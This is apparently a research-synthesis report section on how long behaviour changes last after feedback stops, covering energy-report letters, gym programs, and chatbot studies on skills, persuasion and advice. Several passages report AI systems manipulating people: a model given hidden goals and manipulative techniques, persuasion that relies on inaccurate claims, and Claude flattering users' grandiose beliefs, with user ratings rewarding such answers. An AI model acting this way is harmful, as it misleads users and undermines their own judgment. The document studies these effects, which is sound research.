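The driving experiments measured behaviour for at most about three months after the feedback stopped, which can be too short to tell a slow fade from a fast one. Electricity companies in the United States have followed households for much longer. In three large experiments, households received letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours', and on average roughly 70–90% of the resulting savings remained over the two to three years after the letters stopped. The effects of programs aimed at other behaviour, such as exercise and voting, have mostly lasted far less well. The difference seems to come partly from light bulbs and other equipment that households bought while the letters were arriving, and drivers have fewer such things to buy.

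### Letters that stopped after two years

The company Opower produces the home energy report, a letter that compares a household's recent electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in similar homes and gives a few tips on saving energy. Utilities send it every month or every few months. It offers no prize, although a household that uses less electricity pays a smaller bill.

Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied Opower's three longest-running programs, which covered 234,000 households. The control group got no letters. After about two years, the treated households were randomly divided again into a group that stopped getting letters and a group that continued. The programs had spent $17 to $20 on each household whose letters stopped, at about $1 a letter, so these households had received fewer than 20 letters on average.

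The table shows how much less electricity the treated households used than the control group, in kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. The average household used about 30 kWh a day, so the savings were 2–3%.

| Site | Second year of letters | After letters stopped | Persistence ratio | Same months, letters continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Midwest | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Northwest | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
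| Southwest | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.01 |

The differences between the three ratios could easily be noise, but all three later effects are clearly above zero.

The last column shows how much continuing the letters added, which no driving trial has measured for its own feedback. At all three sites, continuing the letters made the later effect 50–60% larger. In the Northwest, households whose letters stopped kept nearly all of their savings, but households that still got letters saved more and more. Those whose letters stopped therefore ended up saving a third less than they would have if the letters had continued. Further feedback can thus increase savings even when the persistence ratio is near 1.

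These experiments also avoid a problem with the driving trials, whose participants knew that an app was still recording them. A house has an electricity meter before, during and after any program, so the withdrawal period involved no unusual monitoring. However, the financial reward for using less electricity never stopped. At 10 cents per kWh, saving 0.6 kWh a day is worth about $22 a year. The control group faced the same prices, but treated households may have learned from the letters how to lower their bills, much as drivers in the 2021 Snapshot program may have learned how to earn the insurance discount.

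### Fast backsliding, then slow

At the Northwest site, meters recorded electricity use every day, so Allcott and Rogers could see how households responded to each letter. After each of the first four letters, treated households cut their use by about 0.2 kWh a day within a week or two, and then the reduction began to shrink. Among households that got a letter every three months, about half of the first reduction had gone within two months. At the average rate of shrinkage, the reduction after a letter would have disappeared in just over three months, but the next letter arrived before then.

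From the fifth letter on, the immediate drop was less than a fifth as large, and the backsliding was too small to measure. After the letters stopped at two years, the remaining effect shrank by only about 10–20% a year. If it kept shrinking by the same amount each year, it would halve in 2.5 to 5 years.

Allcott and Rogers conclude that the first letters work mainly as reminders. People turn off more lights for a week or two, then lose interest. Repeated letters gradually build what the economists call a capital stock, which can consist of habits or more efficient equipment. For example, a household that needs a new washing machine in the second year may choose an efficient one because of the letters.

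This is the best evidence in any field that more of the effect persists when feedback stops later, but nobody randomly assigned recipients to stop getting letters after the first one. The fast rate of decay was measured in the gaps between letters, which lasted less than three months, and some of the first response might have survived a longer gap. Allcott and Rogers propose an experiment that would settle the matter by stopping the program at many randomly chosen points.

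Because the savings faded slowly, nearly 60% of these households' electricity savings during the study came after their last letter. Regulators had typically assumed that savings end with the letters. Counting the later savings lowers the cost of the program from 3.2–4.4 cents per kWh saved to 1.4–1.8 cents.

It also suggests a cheaper design, sending letters often at first and then less often. The Midwestern utility eventually cut the letters to two a year for the households that still received them. Their savings began to shrink slightly, while savings at the other two sites, which kept the original schedule, continued to grow. But the extra savings cost only 0.7 cents per kWh at the Midwestern utility, compared with 1.8 or 1.9 cents at the other sites. An insurer could likewise move from weekly messages to one every month or two instead of stopping altogether.

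### The part that stays in the house

When people move, they take their habits with them but usually leave insulation and light fittings behind. Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, used this difference to separate the two explanations. From 38 Opower experiments, they selected 139,908 homes whose residents moved away after receiving at least four letters. The letters stopped when the residents moved, but the utility still measured the home's electricity use under its new residents, who had never been in the program.

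Before the move, treated homes used 2.1% less electricity than control homes. Afterwards they used 1.1% less, so about 52% of the effect stayed with the house (95% interval about 26% to 78%). An earlier version of the study, *Do The Effects of Social Nudges Persist?* (Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues, 2017), put the share at 35–55%.

The researchers had no record of what people had bought, but the pattern across homes fits small purchases such as efficient bulbs, door sweeps and weather stripping. In homes with electric heating, where sealing a draught saves electricity, the letters cut use by 5.6% before the move and 3.4% after it. In rented homes, the letters worked about as well as elsewhere before the tenant left, but no measurable saving remained afterwards. Tenants often can't alter the building and have less time to recover the cost of improvements.

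The number of letters seems to matter too. In homes that had received three or fewer, essentially none of the effect remained after the move. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one, because those residents were also the first to leave.

The method assumes that the letters did not affect who moved in. This seems reasonable, because buyers could rarely see a home's past bills and any efficient fittings were probably too small to notice. If energy-conscious buyers did prefer these homes, some of the 52% would reflect the new residents' habits. The method would instead understate the role of equipment if people took their efficient bulbs with them when they moved out.

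Allcott and Rogers had found little evidence that the savings came from equipment. At the Southwestern site, 48 of every 1,000 treated households took part in the utility's rebate and home-improvement schemes, compared with 44 of every 1,000 in the control group. That difference explained less than 2% of the savings. The two findings are compatible because few households claim rebates for small items such as door sweeps.

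The results also allow a rough estimate of how well the habits lasted. Let *K* be the share of the effect due to equipment and *h* the fraction of the rest that survives after the letters stop. If the equipment keeps working, the persistence ratio is

$$R = K + (1-K)\,h$$

The three ratios in the table average 0.79. With *K* at 0.52, *h* is about 0.55, so a little over half of the behavioural part lasted. Measured against the households that kept getting letters, *R* is 0.64 and *h* is about 0.26. These estimates combine different samples, and the uncertainty in *K* alone could put *h* anywhere from zero to about 0.7. Still, the habits probably lasted less well than the overall savings did.

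### Why voting and giving fade

Brandon and colleagues also compared the letters with other programs that tell people how they measure up to others. One year after the programs ended, an average of 65% of the effect on energy and water use remained. For voting, charitable giving, saving money and complying with tax and other rules, the average was 4%.

They attribute the gap to equipment. A household can install a low-energy bulb once and save electricity every evening, but voting takes a new decision at each election. They predict that effects on turnout would last longer where voters can sign up once to receive every future ballot by post.

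The explanation is plausible, but the comparison rests on only four estimates for energy and water, three of them from Allcott and Rogers, and eight for everything else. Where a study had not measured behaviour a year later, the researchers projected the one-year figure from an assumed curve. The programs may also have differed in how often they contacted people, and the Opower results suggest that repeated contact matters.

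A broader meta-analysis by DellaVigna and Linos (2022), which Brandon and colleagues cite, similarly found that each extra day of measuring a nudge was associated with an average effect about 0.7% smaller. If that rate compounded, about 8% of the effect would remain after a year. However, the estimate is imprecise, and longer studies may differ from shorter ones in other ways.

### Four weeks at the gym

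Gyms record visits at the door, so researchers can measure exercise without relying on people's memories. Katy Milkman, Angela Duckworth and colleagues tested 53 programs on more than 60,000 members of the American chain 24 Hour Fitness, according to Penn Today. In *A guide to megastudies*, Duckworth and Milkman (2022) use the term "megastudy" for this kind of experiment, which tests many treatments at the same time in one large sample, with the same objective measure of success.

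Each program lasted four weeks and included a plan for when to work out, text reminders and points that members could exchange for small Amazon credits. Most programs also had an extra feature, and one of the more successful, according to CBS News, discouraged people from missing more than one planned workout in a row. The control group received only a credit of $1.08, about as much as members could expect to earn in most of the programs.

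Ventura Breeze's *Physical activity* reports that the researchers counted gym visits during the four-week programs and for ten weeks afterwards. About 45% of the 53 programs (about 24) raised visits by 9–27% while they were running. Only 8% (about four) had a measurable effect afterwards, according to *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?*, a press release from the publisher Springer Nature. Even if no program had a lasting effect, one or two would probably appear to have one by chance at the usual threshold of P < 0.05.

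The drop from 24 successful programs to four most likely reflects real fading. As in the AAA Foundation trial, losing statistical significance doesn't prove that an effect has faded, but the gym study's follow-up was more than twice as long as the programs, so the later averages should have been at least as precise.

Some of the programs could still have left a small benefit. In the simple habit model from the theory section, 15–39% of a four-week program's effect remains six weeks later. If a program raised visits by 15%, a rise of only about 2–6% would remain, which would be easy to miss in a group of a thousand or so members.

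Programs that lasted longer and paid more have sometimes done better. *The impact of financial incentives on physical activity for employees*, a systematic review, includes two studies of payments for going to the gym. Payments increased attendance while they lasted, but the results at follow-up were inconsistent. The most encouraging results came from a program that paid $10 a visit for eight weeks. At follow-up, the share of people exercising at the gym at least once a week was higher than in the control group, by 9.3 percentage points among existing members and 3.6 points among people who had not been members. This program lasted twice as long as those in the megastudy and paid far more, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

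### Coaches and captains

An app can now match human coaches in some health programs while the coaching lasts. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 368 adults at risk of diabetes to one of two kinds of year-long program. In one, an algorithm chose and timed phone messages about diet, weight and activity for each person, while in the other, human coaches led remote sessions.

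After 12 months, 31.7% of the people with the app and 31.9% of those with a human coach had reached the program's goals for weight, activity or blood sugar. The final measurements were taken when the programs ended, so they don't show whether either group relapsed afterwards. The trial also had no group without coaching, so a persistence ratio can't be calculated. Its result is relevant to fleets considering software coaches, but only while they keep the software running.

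An experiment with Virgin Atlantic captains is more informative about monitoring. In *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, Gosnell, List and Metcalfe tested four ways of getting captains to save fuel: monitoring them, giving them feedback, setting targets, and rewarding them with donations to charity. Captains became more efficient at the fuel-saving tasks the researchers had chosen, and their job satisfaction rose. Monitoring and targets had the clearest effects.

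If monitoring alone can improve the work of experienced professionals, it may have been one of the most effective parts of the driving trials, and it continued after the feedback stopped. This would help explain why gentler braking lasted while the recorder was on, but claims rose after insurance customers removed theirs. The comparison between pilots and drivers is only suggestive, because an airline can question a captain about wasted fuel, whereas nobody could penalise the volunteers in the AAA Foundation trial for speeding.

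### What a driver could keep

The home energy reports had the most durable effects. They combined equipment that works without further effort, a long period of repetition and a financial incentive that continued, since saving energy still lowered the bill. The four-week gym programs had none of these features. Because the three occur together, the evidence can't show how much each contributed, although the study of people who moved gives good reason to think that equipment mattered.

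The 2021 Snapshot trial fits this pattern fairly well. Drivers in the successful groups had a phone mount, ten weeks of practice and a discount that still depended on their phone use. The mount had no effect by itself, but like a low-energy bulb, it may help only once somebody has a reason to use it.

Equipment purchases explain changes in braking and acceleration less well. They don't explain why drivers in the AAA Foundation trial still accelerated more gently six weeks later. A skill may last without equipment, or six weeks may have been too short to see the effect fade.

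The length of the feedback period may matter as well as the number of messages. Drivers in that trial got 12 weekly messages, nearly as many as the letters households received over two years. But two years give people many more chances to replace an appliance or establish a routine for each season, while few drivers replace a phone or a car in 12 weeks.

The energy savings are also small, which limits the comparison with driving. A household can cut its electricity use by 2% by replacing a few bulbs and hardly notice. The driving programs cut speeding and harsh events by 11–25%, and changes that large may be harder to keep up. Electricity bills also combine all of a home's electricity use, so the lasting 2% could come from a minority of households that made one big change. If driving feedback worked the same way, most drivers would not change.

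Fleets could adapt the method that Brandon and colleagues used, because drivers often change vehicles. If some drivers switch vehicles after a company ends its coaching, an improvement that stays with the driver comes from skill or habit, while one that stays with the vehicle and benefits the next driver comes from equipment such as a mount or a speed limiter. The NIOSH study could not make this comparison because its researchers could not reliably link videos to individual drivers, but a fleet whose drivers sign in at the start of each shift already has the records to do it.

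## What remains after people stop using a conversational AI

Drivers who receive a score still do the driving themselves, whereas a conversational AI (a chatbot such as ChatGPT) can write an email or solve an equation for its users. These users may learn from the answers, or they may miss the practice that would have built the skill. After they stop using the chatbot, they can end up worse off than people who never had it.

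In experiments, the benefits of using a conversational AI have sometimes lasted after people stopped using it and sometimes not. Customer-support agents who had followed an AI assistant's suggestions still worked faster when the assistant crashed. But school students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later test than students who had practised without one. In another study, about 40% of a chatbot's effect on people's political opinions remained after a month. In a trial of personal advice, most people said they had acted on what a chatbot advised, but two to three weeks later they felt no better than people who had only chatted about their hobbies.

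Most of these studies used models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Newer models may teach better, but they can also do more of the user's work.

### Support agents during outages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents working for a large software company. An assistant built on GPT-3 read each customer's chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet have it. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% among the less skilled and less experienced.

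The assistant's occasional failures, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, work as very short withdrawal periods. On one morning in September 2020, for example, a software engineer crashed it with a load test.

Compared with before agents had the assistant, their chats were about 10–15% shorter when it was working and about 15–25% shorter during outages. That would put the persistence ratio above 1, but outages were rare and customers may have brought different problems during them, so the figures don't show that agents were faster without help.

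Agents who lost the assistant one month after getting it were hardly faster than before they had it, while those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. This is consistent with gradual learning from the assistant. Agents also get faster with ordinary experience, but the comparison with colleagues who did not yet have the assistant should remove most of that effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also divided the agents by how many suggestions they followed in their first month. Those who followed many were soon faster during outages, while those who ignored most were no faster than before, even after months of access. Agents who try a suggestion see how the customer reacts, which may be how they learn. But nobody randomly assigned agents to follow suggestions, and the ones who did may have been more eager to improve anyway.

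The company's older training resembled a weekly driving score. Managers reviewed a few conversations a week and often told agents only that a number, such as their time per chat, was bad. The assistant instead suggested what to say during the chat.

The outage results cover only speed, because the researchers did not know whether each chat solved the customer's problem. Even when the assistant was working, the quality of the most skilled agents' conversations fell slightly, yet these agents followed more of its suggestions over time. They may have stopped making an effort when an adequate reply was already on the screen.

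A newer trial has a stronger design but does not answer the same question. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform, in which an assistant made customer service faster and raised customers' ratings, most of all for agents whose ratings had been lowest. The paper leaves to future research whether agents learn from the assistant or lose skill.

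### Better practice, worse tests

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested what students had learned after practising with GPT-4. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised maths problems, some with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI. They all then took a test without AI in the same class session. The table, based on figures from KQED, compares both AI groups with the students who practised without AI.

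| Help during practice | Practice problems solved correctly | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% more | About the same |

The ordinary chatbot's effect went from positive to negative when students lost access to it. Crowding out would also produce a negative persistence ratio, but a simpler explanation is that students who copied answers had practised less than the control group by the time of the test.

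The safeguards mostly prevented this loss, but they did not produce a lasting gain. Students with the tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as the control group but then did no better on the test. A school that judged the tutor by its practice results would have overestimated its benefit. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap with logic puzzles, where people's performance with AI systematically overstated how well they did alone afterwards.

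The loss can appear within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people. "Persistence" here means continuing to try at a hard problem. In the two experiments on fractions, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and it had been given the solutions in advance. After 11 or 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone.

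In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these last problems and the control group solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and people with the chatbot could pass this check without knowing any maths. Exclusions removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so more weak students remained in the AI group.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the chatbot. The AI group solved 71% of the problems and the control group 77% (P = 0.019), so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

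How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. The 61% who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the fraction problems alone, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, far more than the control group, probably because they were already better at maths or more determined.

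Grace Liu and colleagues tested people seconds after removing the chatbot and did not pay them more for correct answers. Some participants may just have been annoyed to lose it. The experiments therefore show an immediate negative effect, but not whether it would last until the next day.

Two studies with longer gaps before testing had different results. Grace Liu and colleagues cite work by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did lastingly worse. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found a possible lasting benefit. They randomly assigned more than 6,000 American middle-school students to maths practice software with or without AI help, and tested them a week later. Some students also had to meet a mastery standard based on getting three answers right in a row.

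*Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports that students with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. The evidence of learning a week later was strongest for students who had both the AI and the mastery rule, but it was only marginally significant and mostly limited to material they had practised. The rule may have helped by making it harder to complete the exercise with answers taken from the AI.

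In one experiment, 334 university students had 25 minutes to study an economics text, some of them with a GPT-4 tutor that drew on the course materials. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a blog post about the results, reports that access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it throughout scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who first had to study alone, which suggests that students don't need to struggle alone before they get help.

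The results may differ from those at the Turkish school because the tasks were different. A chatbot can finish a maths exercise for a student, leaving nothing to practise, but a student who asks it to explain a confusing paragraph still has to understand and remember the paragraph.

### A semester with a tutor that few students used

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest university trial. It randomly assigned 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, whose courses had 2,379 students in autumn 2025, to teach with or without a GPT-4o study assistant. The results are hard to interpret. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference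 that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

These grades do not measure what students could do without the tutor. Students had access to it throughout the semester, and a final course grade normally includes homework as well as exams. The trial had no withdrawal period, so it can't show whether students lost skill, learned less in the first place or handed in less work. Jing Liu and colleagues did find that students with access took part much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes.

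It is also doubtful that the tutor caused the lower grades. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the tutor affected only its users, their grades would have had to fall by about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 / 0.15) to produce the average difference of 0.29 across all courses. That would move an average student to about the bottom 3% of the class.

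The tutor could have affected the other students, for example by making AI seem more acceptable and encouraging them to use ChatGPT. Chance differences between instructors are at least as plausible an explanation, since each group had only 15 instructors and some grade more strictly than others. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the study, told Inside Higher Ed that "we don't have clear findings" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university has held off on offering the tutor to everyone.

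This was also a weak test of tutoring. The assistant answered questions directly unless the instructor switched it to a mode that guided students towards the answer, and only two instructors ended the semester in that mode. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

Jing Liu has also studied a maths tutor called Goblins that 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona could use. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that students who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Motivated students may both practise more and score higher anyway, a weakness this comparison shares with Cambridge Mobile Telematics' study of drivers who often open their app.

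A smaller comparison at the University of Massachusetts found no major difference in exam results between a class that could not use AI and one that received permission and guidance to use it (Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2025). Both classes had the same lectures, homework and exams. The class with AI met in the afternoon, when students had historically done slightly worse, so similar results could hide a small benefit from AI.

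### Doctors without the detection aid

The people in these learning studies were mostly beginners, but experts may lose skill too. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in Poland studied doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors' hospitals had introduced an AI system that detects such growths in colonoscopy video. It is an image-recognition system rather than a chatbot, and works somewhat like the warning light in a truck's cab.

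According to The Decoder, the researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four centres performed without AI, some in the three months before the AI system was introduced and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, or 60 fewer patients in every 1,000. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

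Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspects the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. A doctor who is used to the software flagging growths may search the screen less carefully, even when the software is off.

The study can't establish this because it had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. Anything else that changed at these hospitals could have caused the fall. The doctors may have been busier in the later months, or patients with a higher risk of adenomas may have been more likely to get a colonoscopy with AI, leaving lower-risk patients in the unaided group. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but that can't remove every such difference.

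Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. This makes it less likely that one or two doctors caused the fall, but a change that affected all four centres, such as a different mix of patients, could still explain it.

Even if the AI did cause the fall in detection rates, nobody knows how long it would last. The doctors were still using the system for other patients, so the study measured what happened when they alternated between working with and without it. A month without the AI might have restored their old habits. To find out, hospitals could introduce the system at randomly chosen times and later switch it off at some sites, while recording detection rates throughout.

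### Opinions a month after the conversation

A chatbot can also change people's beliefs, which they can keep without practice. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, and the effect was just as large two months later.

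Changes in political opinion have proved less durable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. When the researchers contacted participants again one month after the first of their three studies, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

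In that study, talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points, or 41%, more than reading a 200-word message from it. This implies that a conversation moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that about 4 points remained after a month. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every day, it would halve about every three weeks, and only about 6% would be left after three months. But it may have dropped in the first few days and then stayed steady, and a single follow-up isn't enough to tell which happened.

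Some of the drop may reflect initial overstatement rather than forgetting. People who have just spent nine minutes with a persuasive chatbot may report more agreement than they feel, and they have less reason to do so a month later. In that case, the real change was smaller than 10 points, and a larger share of it lasted than the ratio suggests.

Conspiracy beliefs may stay weaker because they depend on specific claims, such as a supposed flaw in an official report, and a good rebuttal removes the reason for believing. Changes in opinion about taxes or immigration may fade more because these opinions depend partly on values, and people keep hearing arguments from the other side. The studies also differed in country, model and measure of belief, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

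A lasting change of belief can be for the worse. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they gave people many facts, or what looked like facts. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Someone who still believes an inaccurate claim a month later is worse off, but that belief affects the persistence ratio in the same way as a lasting correction.

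Newer models may have a larger initial effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI is now more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, but a larger initial effect will not necessarily fade more slowly.

### From changed minds to changed behaviour

A change of opinion is weak evidence that behaviour will change. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could persuade 14,779 people to take actions such as signing real petitions and giving money to charity. The chatbots raised petition signing by up to 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, and they warn that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to what people will do.

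Signing a petition takes a few seconds and is hard to undo. The signature remains after the signer loses interest, just as an efficient light bulb stays in place after a household loses interest in its energy reports. A chatbot can therefore have a lasting effect on a petition or a charity's bank balance even if its influence on people fades.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, followed people for longer in a trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The institute recruited 2,302 people representative of the British public. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

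By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received advice about hobbies. Everyone in the trial received advice, so it is hard to say how many people did something they would not have done otherwise. Someone already planning to see a doctor, for example, could truthfully report following the advice to see one.

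The survey also relied on people's own reports, and some may have wanted to give the answer they thought the researchers hoped for. The question was whether they had followed the advice, and both a person who went running once and a person who now runs every morning could answer yes. The result is good evidence that a single conversation can influence people's decisions over the following weeks, but it does not show that anyone formed a new habit.

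People were slightly more likely to say they followed GPT-4o's advice when it had their personal details and earlier survey answers (77.7%, compared with 73.6% when it did not). Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect might be larger for commercial chatbots, which can remember many earlier conversations.

People did not seem more cautious when the stakes were higher. More than 60% said they had followed advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification.

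Following the advice did not make people measurably better off than the control group. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. Two to three weeks later, the difference had disappeared. People who said they had followed the advice reported better well-being than those who had not, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. It may only show that people who were ready to make a change were also starting to feel better.

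The average did not seem to hide serious harm to a minority either. About 6–8% of participants reported clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up, but the share was similar in every group, including those who had talked about their hobbies. The trial tested one short conversation, with a filter that removed potentially harmful replies, so it provides little evidence about people in distress who talk to a chatbot every day.

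## What the evidence implies for AI systems that steer many users

Insurers measure drivers, send them messages and reward them. A study app, a shopping assistant or a chatbot can do much the same to far more people, which suggests the following argument:

1. AI services can measure, message and reward their users continuously.
2. Feedback of this kind changes behaviour modestly while it runs.
3. Some of the change can outlast the feedback.
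4. Whoever defines the score chooses the direction of the change.
5. Even a small change matters if it affects many people.

The driving trials support the claims that feedback can change behaviour and that the change can last. The claims about measurement, direction and scale need more qualification.

### What a chatbot company can see

An insurer's app records the driving itself, while a chatbot company mostly records what people type. If someone asks for help ending a friendship and gets a draft message, the company usually can't tell whether the person sent it.

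Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to learn how often people came away with false beliefs, value judgments that were not really their own, or actions that conflicted with their values. They could rarely observe these outcomes, so they mainly rated each conversation's potential to cause one. In a few cases, users came back and described what had happened. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

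A service can measure more when the behaviour happens inside it, as with purchases on a shopping site or exercises in a study app. Chatbots seldom pay their users, but this may not matter much, since safer driving earned people less than $3 in the AAA Foundation trial. A chatbot can also praise users for free, and Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude emphatically endorsed users' grandiose beliefs about themselves.

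### Effects during and after a conversation

The successful driving programs cut risky behaviour by roughly 10–30%, while others had no detectable effect, often because few people used them. These figures are a poor guide to chatbots, for which there is now more direct evidence.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for one side of a policy question or steering a decision about money or health. The researchers told it to use manipulative techniques in one condition, and in another gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. The control group read information cards that favoured the same kind of conclusion, so the comparison shows the effect of a conversation beyond that of slanted reading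 material.

Afterwards, participants rated their beliefs again and chose whether to make two commitments, one of them with money. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between subjects and between countries. The researchers measured both right after the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether the changes lasted. In the earlier persuasion experiments, about 40% of a chatbot's effect on political opinions remained after a month, so some influence can last, but how much has to be measured for each service.

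### A score can steer without anyone choosing the direction

A lenient phone score was probably one reason that drivers in the AAA Foundation trial improved their braking but not their phone use. Designers don't always get the change they want, though. Some drivers in New South Wales seem to have learned from the warning light that they could go faster on rural roads.

The most important score for a chatbot may be one that its users never see. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the resulting changes to the model may in turn affect users. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trained only on these ratings could unintentionally make its chatbot worse for users.

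The ratings may partly reflect a real wish to hand over decisions, which isn't always harmful. They also come from the minority of users who give feedback. But Sharma and colleagues found a similar weakness in a model that predicts which answers people will prefer. It sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

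Whoever defines the score therefore influences the direction in which behaviour changes, but may not foresee how. It is too strong to say that they choose the direction.

### From 2 billion hours to 19 million

The federal report on the Snapshot trials contains a good example of how a small effect can become a huge number. The best program cut handheld phone use by 90 seconds per hour, and Americans drive about 70 billion hours a year. Ebert and colleagues conclude that offering the program at scale could prevent "close to 2 billion" hours of distracted driving a year. The exact product is

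$$\frac{90}{3600} \times 70 \text{ billion} = 1.75 \text{ billion hours}$$

This assumes that every driver in the country would take part and respond like the volunteers. Only 8% of the invited customers enrolled, and all of them already had usage-based insurance, which about a fifth of American customers have. To qualify, they also had to be handling a phone for at least 2 minutes per hour. Judging by the 2019 participants, about two-thirds of customers would meet that threshold.

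| Who takes part | Hours driven a year | Handheld use prevented a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every driver | 70 billion | 1.75 billion hours |
| 8% of drivers | 5.6 billion | 141 million hours |
| 8% of drivers with usage-based insurance | 1.1 billion | 28 million hours |
| Only those of them with enough phone use to qualify | 0.75 billion | 19 million hours |

The final figure is about 1% of the first. Even the estimate of 19 million hours depends on the effect lasting a year, far longer than the researchers measured it, and it covers only handheld phone use.

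An insurer could prevent more handheld use by making the program standard instead of asking for volunteers. If all qualifying customers with usage-based insurance responded as well as the volunteers did, the program would prevent about 230 million hours of handheld use a year, though the true figure would probably be lower.

Low enrolment doesn't make the program less cost-effective, because the total cost is lower when fewer drivers take part. At $18 per driver and 310 hours of driving a year, each dollar prevents about 26 minutes of handheld use. The federal report gives the cost as less than $1 per 25 hours, but its own figures are consistent with 25 minutes, so "hours" is probably a misprint.

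Most AI services don't need to recruit people into a program, because a company can turn on a new feature for everyone overnight. The 8% figure therefore doesn't apply. But the company can't assume that everyone will respond like the participants in an experiment.

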